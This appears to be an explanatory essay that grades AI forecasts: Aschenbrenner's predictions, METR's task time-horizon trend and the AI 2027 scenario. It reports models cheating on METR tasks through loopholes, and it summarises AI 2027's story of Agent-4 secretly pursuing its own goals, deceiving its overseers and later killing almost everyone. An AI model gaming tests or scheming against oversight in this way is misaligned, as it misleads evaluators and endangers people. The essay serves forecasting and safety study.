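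Aschenbrenner's investment forecast was, if anything, too low. He guessed that the world would spend about $150 billion on AI computing in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of about $320 billion for 2025, most of it apparently for data centres, and spending in 2026 has exceeded his projection.

He also expected electricity to limit construction more than chips would, and American companies to turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines and an order by Meta for ten gas plants to supply one site in Louisiana. The evidence is weaker for his forecast that AI would use 5% of American electricity in 2026. A mid-2025 estimate of 2.3% to 2.9% seemed consistent with that forecast, but it included power that companies had contracted for and were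 not yet using.

### Test scores and the $100 billion claim

He predicted progress on tests of knowledge well. When he wrote, the hardest common benchmark was GPQA, a set of science questions on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored about 80%. The best model scored about 60%, and he expected models to beat the test within "the next generation or two". GPT-5 later scored 88.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%.

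He also correctly predicted that models would think for longer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon followed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this as foresight because the approach was not yet the consensus inside the companies. He still deserves somewhat less credit because he had worked at OpenAI until spring 2024 and listed San Francisco gossip among his sources.

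His forecast that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 is harder to judge because he named no test. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office tasks, which suggests that the forecast came true for short, well-specified assignments. But a graduate's job also includes work that nobody has specified. The deadline for his forecast that AI would do a researcher's job is the end of 2027.

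Aschenbrenner estimated when a single big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach a $100 billion annual run rate from AI, meaning its latest month's AI revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months. He assumed that a company would be at $10 billion in early 2025, "very naively" extended the doubling, and arrived at mid-2026.

Microsoft reported $13 billion in January 2025, and OpenAI reached $10 billion that June, a few months later than he had expected. In March 2026 some graders called the $100 billion claim his clearest miss, because the best figure they could find was about $60 billion. That was premature, since the date was still months away and, by his own arithmetic, $60 billion in March would have been ahead of schedule. A company that starts at $10 billion in early 2025 and doubles every six months has $40 billion a year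 later, $80 billion in mid-2026 and $100 billion only in the autumn.

Mid-2026 passed without any big technology company reporting AI revenue at that rate, so his forecast was wrong on its strictest wording. But in the same chapter's summary he had written "by ~2026", which allows until the end of the year, and that deadline had not yet passed by autumn. In a later chapter he wrote of $100 billion in revenues for "big tech companies", which a generous reader could take as a combined total. He gave no probability for any of these versions beyond "plausibly".

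### Open models and stolen secrets

In 2024 anyone could download models that were nearly as good as the best private ones. Aschenbrenner expected this to change "in the next couple years". He argued in *Lock Down the Labs* that because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, a few American companies would build up a lead equivalent to having ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Some graders have judged this forecast plainly wrong, citing Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4.

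Whether he was right is less clear when the lead he forecast is converted into time. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a tenfold advantage is a lead of one year and a hundredfold advantage is a lead of two. Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best private ones have ranged from three months to about a year. A gap of a year would match the bottom of his range, but a gap of three months would make him wrong. Developers of open models can also narrow the gap by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. That makes a private lead less useful even where it exists and weakens his case that guarding secrets would keep rivals years behind.

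His forecast that American companies would pull ahead also depended on their secrets not leaking. In the same chapter he predicted that they would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months. That deadline passed in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a successful theft may never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* states that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but that judgement doesn't show what, if anything, was taken. A leak would also give Aschenbrenner an excuse for the forecast about open models.

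### The government project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre "around 26/27" as officials saw what AI could do, perhaps after a frightening demonstration such as AI hacking critical infrastructure. The leading companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and democratic countries would form a coalition.

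By May 2026 none of this had happened, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In November 2025 President Trump signed an order, the Genesis Mission, that used similar language and directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI in science. Neither brought the companies under government direction. The administration also went against Aschenbrenner's advice by loosening controls on chip exports to China and approving large shipments to the Gulf states, where he had warned against building data centres. Those decisions don't falsify his forecast of a government project.

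The deadline for that forecast has not passed either. In *The Project*, the chapter devoted to it, Aschenbrenner wrote that the project would be under way "by late 26/27/28". A grader who called the forecast false in the spring of 2026 did so before the earliest of those dates, and the latest is the end of 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* therefore calls its own verdict provisional.

When the deadline comes, people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true, because Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalisation and might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On the loosest reading, the $200 million defence contract that Anthropic has already signed is a small start to such a project. But he also predicted, more specifically, that the core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location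 to build AGI under government protection.

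## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Aschenbrenner rated AI models by comparing them with schoolchildren, which gave him nothing he could measure. Ordinary benchmarks helped little, because a test hard enough for the newest model is far too hard for older ones, and new models soon score close to full marks on it. In March 2025 METR, the evaluation group whose results he had quoted, proposed rating old and new models on one scale, by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

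According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies now try to outdo one another on the chart of that trend, and Wall Street investors study it for signs that the boom is fading. *AI 2027* also bases its model partly on the trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files contains commands for the computer. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores every task.

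The researchers then timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by people with relevant skills and an average of about five years of experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no measured time. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and leaving out the failed attempts may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

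Each model attempted each task about eight times. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, their formula can be written as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

For each model, the fit estimates *h*, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is 50%, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in an hour.

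Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The best-fitting line showed the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If the chosen tasks were easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change.

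### The forecast of month-long tasks

The paper extrapolated the trend line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The researchers chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn how their workplace operates and start being useful. They expected AI to reach this task length in mid-2029. Their 80% range starts in mid-2028, and the paper gives its end as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another.

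Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each, which gives the central date of June 2029. If each doubling takes only four months, the date moves up to the summer of 2027. The paper also included a forecast based on the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, which gave a chance of about 50% that AI would reach 167 hours by the end of 2027. That forecast relied on only seven models and was presented with little confidence.

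The forecast depended on the trend continuing and on the results carrying over from test tasks to real software work. It also covered only software tasks, at a 50% success rate. Many readers mistook it for a forecast of AGI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* tried to correct this. On the corrected reading, the slow original trend was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, since it put even month-long software tasks well after 2027.

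Kwa and colleagues also wrote that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, while training models to act on their own and AI's help with AI research could speed it up. METR staff have since spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying AI's help with AI research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Progress was faster than the first trend

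The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and compares two rates of growth with what METR measured.

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
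| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Within six months, the seven-month doubling trend had proved too slow. It implied 3.3 hours for Opus 4.6, below even the bottom of METR's 95% range, 5.3 hours. The case for a doubling time shorter than four months is weaker. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and the table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before the correction. If those two figures fell by the full 20%, they would be 2.9 and 4.3 hours, close to a four-month doubling.

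Estimates of this trend's doubling time differ mainly because they start from different years. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of 228 tasks and calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. A later start excludes the slow early years, but it also leaves fewer models, so a single unusual result can shift the estimate.

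The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, and this alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The required success rate has affected the pace much less. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days.

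Even people who knew the data well were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

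### Why the readings became unreliable in 2026

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little to set an upper bound. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% point ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the low end means a doubling every five months and the high end a doubling every two.

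METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that were eight hours or longer, and it used estimates for the rest. Timing someone on a two-week task is slow and expensive, and the person may fail. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in the spring, at roughly 16 hours, and it considers any longer measurement on those tasks unreliable.

Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure, because some tasks have loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. In June METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not regard the values as robust. The horizon is longer if METR counts those runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. Because there are so few long tasks, scoring a handful of runs differently can change the result a great deal.

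Some forecasters began to infer horizons from other scores instead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the rule still holds for horizons much longer than those it was based on.

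On 20 November 2026 METR published results on new tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. For September 2026, when Astra came out, a four-month doubling from February 2025 gives 27 hours, and the original seven-month trend gives less than seven. If the second-hand report is right, progress has stayed at or above the faster rate, though METR measured the earlier models on different tasks.

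METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a human researcher achieves more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that people spent roughly $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. These are modest results for models that were near the limit of METR's older test, but they come from one heavily optimised problem, and the estimate of what people spent is very uncertain.

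### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace office workers, citing METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Because a program scores the tasks, they leave little room for judgement. They involve no other people, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

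Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy half. This is good evidence that the tidiest tasks alone don't produce the trend. It still leaves part of the question open, because even the messiest task in the set was scored automatically.

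They also tested AI agents on real problems that METR's staff had recorded in its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A horizon of ten hours therefore means ten hours for a capable newcomer, which could be one hour for someone who knows the code.

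By late 2026 companies had published records of real work. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of task at which their agents succeed 80% of the time on actual research. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Staff's familiarity with the work may explain much of the gap. If they judge a task's length by their own speed, and a newcomer would need ten times as long, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four, which is still a large error for anyone who planned to replace staff based on METR's chart.

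Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones.

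Critics of the 50% bar are also concerned about dependability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but rejected the measure built on them. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to both the 50% bar and the use of human time to measure difficulty. METR responds to the first objection with the 80% horizon, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate. METR has no answer yet for work where one failure in five is too many. Kwa and colleagues could not measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and a 99% horizon would require nearly perfect tasks, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could pass more than 98%.

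The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well across METR's tasks taken together. A straight line relating average success to the logarithm of task length accounts for 83% of the variation. Task length predicts much less about a particular kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

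### Beyond software

The 2025 paper did not cover law, medicine, management or manual work, and it warned that horizons could differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including driving and operating a computer. Because it had to rely on other groups' benchmarks, many with less robust data, it is a weaker reply than the one about messiness.

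The November 2026 results included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

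METR's forecast of month-long software tasks is still open, but on its own scale it looks too cautious. If the longest time horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours, two more doublings would bring it to a month. That would happen in spring 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and by the end of 2027 even at the old rate of seven months. Both dates fall before the forecast's 80% range begins. The condition that the results carry over to real work is much further from being met, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Employees also seldom spend a month on one self-contained task. Much of their time goes on working with other people and finding out what needs doing, which the time horizon has never measured.

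## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario and its grading

METR's trend projects when AI could complete month-long software tasks, but not what companies and governments would do with such AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes scenarios that forecast this. The best known is *AI 2027*, which he and four co-authors published on 3 April 2025. Readers had some reason to take it seriously, because a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021 had predicted events well.

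### The 2021 forecast

The earlier post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, gave a forecast for each year from 2022 to 2026. It was published more than a year before ChatGPT, and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with correctly predicting that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power when a model runs, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million.

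They also concede that it got many things wrong. Kokotajlo expected the internet to split into political blocs, each with its own censorship and persuasive AI, and he has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. He also predicted at least one advance too late. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human opponents in an online league in 2022.

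His best predictions were about technology and spending, and his clearest miss was about how society would respond. His correct predictions about chip exports and step-by-step reasoning were specific and far from obvious in 2021. But many people wrote forecasts that year, and readers went back to this one because it had done well. One good scenario is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks, especially when the author's own team picks the examples.

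### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American AI developer is in the lead. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2026, China gathers its AI companies into a national project, and American firms hire fewer junior programmers. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and research then accelerates sharply.

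| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's latest model | Speed of its software research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which does much of the routine coding | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | A cheaper Agent-1, on public sale | 1.9 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

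Agent-4 secretly pursues its own goals. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence of this, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, the successor wins the government's trust, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose written reasoning people can check. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, and humanity survives, although a very small group holds enormous power. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome, but they recommend neither.

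The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027, though according to one of them, most of their modes were 2027 or 2028. But a story written by always choosing the likeliest next event will probably reach AGI earlier than even its authors' modes. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. Choosing the likeliest duration for each step gives a total of ten months, but the chance that all ten steps are that quick is only 0.6%. The most likely total is 22 months, because the most likely number of slow steps is four.

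### The timeline model and titotal's criticism

Alongside the story, the team published a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning AI that can do any programming task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length such a coder would need. Another estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, and then added time for each remaining difference between the test and real work. The team simulated both versions many times, varying the uncertain inputs. Eli Lifland's run of the model gave a median of December 2028, but he expected the model to have flaws and put his own median at 2030.

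In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal published a long criticism of the model. His main target was the assumption, which the team gave a large weight, that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*t* = 10*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large *n* becomes, *t* never exceeds 10*d*, so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and a superhuman coder needs one of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, getting there takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. If the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, about one second, it would take 42 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same two cases would take 73 and 118 months. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed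 shape of the curve, since a starting horizon a thousand times shorter delays the result by only about five months.

Titotal argued that the team had done little to justify this shape and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. He also showed that several different curves could pass through the existing points and lead to very different dates.

The team replied that some acceleration is unavoidable, because if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen through steady doubling. Another critic answered that superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than one person could manage in a career, perhaps ten years of programming, and that steady doubling would eventually reach it. The team's argument shows that steady doubling can't last forever, but not that the doublings will start to shorten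 before the horizon reaches ten years, as an early date requires.

They conceded other points. They apologised for a graph they had posted on social media, which was supposed to show a typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 but did not closely match their model's output. They dropped an argument that relied on the difference between companies' public and internal models. They also agreed that their RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with their time-horizon forecasts, and paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors.

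The dispute affected the model more than the scenario, because the team had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its trend. Progress since then has not settled the dispute. Three doublings take 12.2 months on the accelerating curve and 13.5 months on the steady one, a difference smaller than the error in METR's measurements.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The team used a separate takeoff model for the months after March 2027. For each stage, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI and divides that by the speed-up from the AI available at the time. For example, if people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the coder makes research five times as fast, the stage would take under ten months. It would actually take less, because the AI improves along the way. Later stages would take people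 decades without AI, but by then AI would make research hundreds of times as fast.

The most common objection is that researchers need computing power for their experiments, so even a million AI researchers would be limited by the available chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that better researchers get more from the same chips, and that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power stops growing, overall progress is still five times as fast as before (0.5 × 10).

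That calculation is right, but it assumes the tenfold gain that critics doubt. Researchers who found better algorithms since 2020 had rapidly growing computing power for testing them, so their record doesn't show how fast anyone could find algorithms without that growth. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that a shortage of computing power would slow research, and their dates depend on how much. In August 2026 they corrected a newer version of the model to include the time it takes to train a system before anyone can use an improvement, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

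### Reality at 65% of the scenario's pace

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication, but OpenAI took until October, six to seven months after publication. That gives a multiplier of about 0.4, and the team calculated 0.44.

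| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | The model's central path to a March 2027 coder | Close to that path | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Near the level the team had assumed at the start | 0.17 |
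| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly as predicted, except for the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. Scores started at 72% and rose only 2.5 points, while AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13. Respondents to a survey of AI forecasts for 2025 were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the best score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

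The time-horizon result depends on which line the team compares it with. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the faulty graph. Using the correct line is fair because it shows what the model forecast, but people who read only the faulty graph in 2025 saw a faster forecast than the one that held up.

The figure of 0.17 for research speed-up partly reflects a starting value that was too high. After the scenario came out, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in April 2025. Suppose they had expected the speed-up to rise from 10% to 30% over the year, and it really rose from 2% to 12%. It would have grown half as much as expected but covered only a tenth of the scenario's path, because it finished just above the scenario's starting point. The wrong starting value still counts against the forecast, since research speed-up drives everything in the scenario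 after January 2027.

Their best guess was that no leading company had done a much larger training run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose too little for them to be sure.

Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the takeoff begins in December 2027 and, by the same calculation, superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it adjusted the takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

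### What self-grading can hide

The 65% depends on how the team averaged. They sorted the predictions into categories, scored each category and combined the scores, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, where the scenario had done well. The team preferred the categories because they cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips companies had. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made their forecast look worse. The averaging method also changes when the takeoff begins, from May 2027 at 84% to April 2028 at 58%.

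Forecasters who grade their own work know what they meant, but they also have a reputation at stake. The AI 2027 team wrote down numbers in advance and published the full list of results, so others can recalculate the score. The qualitative predictions leave more room for judgement, and the team found most of them on pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team listed this as a possible counterexample but did not settle the question, because users had provoked part of the behaviour. It reached a firmer judgement on the race between companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind, while the team judged the real lead to be two months at most.

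The team later raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and when it graded the scenario again in August 2026, it got 70% to 90%. Part of the change came from removing the older predictions, including the failed one about SWE-bench, along with some about computing power that had gone well, so the August and February results aren't directly comparable. But by August, revenue had also pulled further ahead of the scenario, and the leading companies' valuations had caught up with it.

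The August review found that the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had described events well. The next one, "China Wakes Up", had mostly failed, since the Chinese government had not merged its AI companies into one project. The scenario had China six months behind, which was close to one estimate of four months. In the scenario, OpenBrain was secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by that point, but the team doubted that any real company was. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

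Even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would be little evidence for the most important part of the forecast. The scenario mostly extends existing trends until the end of 2026, and many people who reject its ending would have made similar forecasts for revenue and chips. Its distinctive claim is that progress then speeds up more than tenfold within nine months. Grading with a multiplier assumes that reality is following the same path at a different speed, but slow and steady progress would produce much the same readings so far.

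### Longer timelines in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

The team moved its forecasts later during 2025. At the start of 2026 it released a new model built around a milestone it calls the "automated coder", the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

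By April both had moved back towards their original dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Based on METR's revised tasks and the newest models, they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. They also pointed to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose revenue had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

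The new model's dates still depended on the assumption titotal had attacked, that progress would speed up. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings, which at four months each would take 36 months, until early 2029. To get there by mid-2028, the doublings have to get shorter, either on their own or because AI helps with the research.

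In August the team added a method that avoids it. They estimated how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, called this coding uplift, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift of an automated coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo put *U* at 2, *A* at 20 and *d* at five months, which gives 4.2 doublings and about 21 months, or May 2028. Nobody knows the true value of *U*. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. The date moves to spring 2029 if *U* is 1.2 and to autumn 2027 if it is 4.

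Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons and company revenue as from coding uplift, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods himself, and the team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they already believed. The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's.

### November 2026: five months ahead

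On 10 November the team moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather use it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028.

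Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this the team calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's more precise estimate of the total was 1.9 times the old rate, and adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives nearly the same number, 1.72. But METR would not have been surprised by any total between 1.3 and 3, for which the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6.

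A figure of 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 because 1.9 is the speed of software research alone, while 1.7 is the speed of all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips. If chips contribute half and AI doesn't speed up that half, software research has to run at 2.4 times its old pace to bring the total to 1.7. The scenario doesn't reach 2.4 until after the end of 2026. By the team's fuller calculation, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, the team had graded the scenario's pace at 65%.

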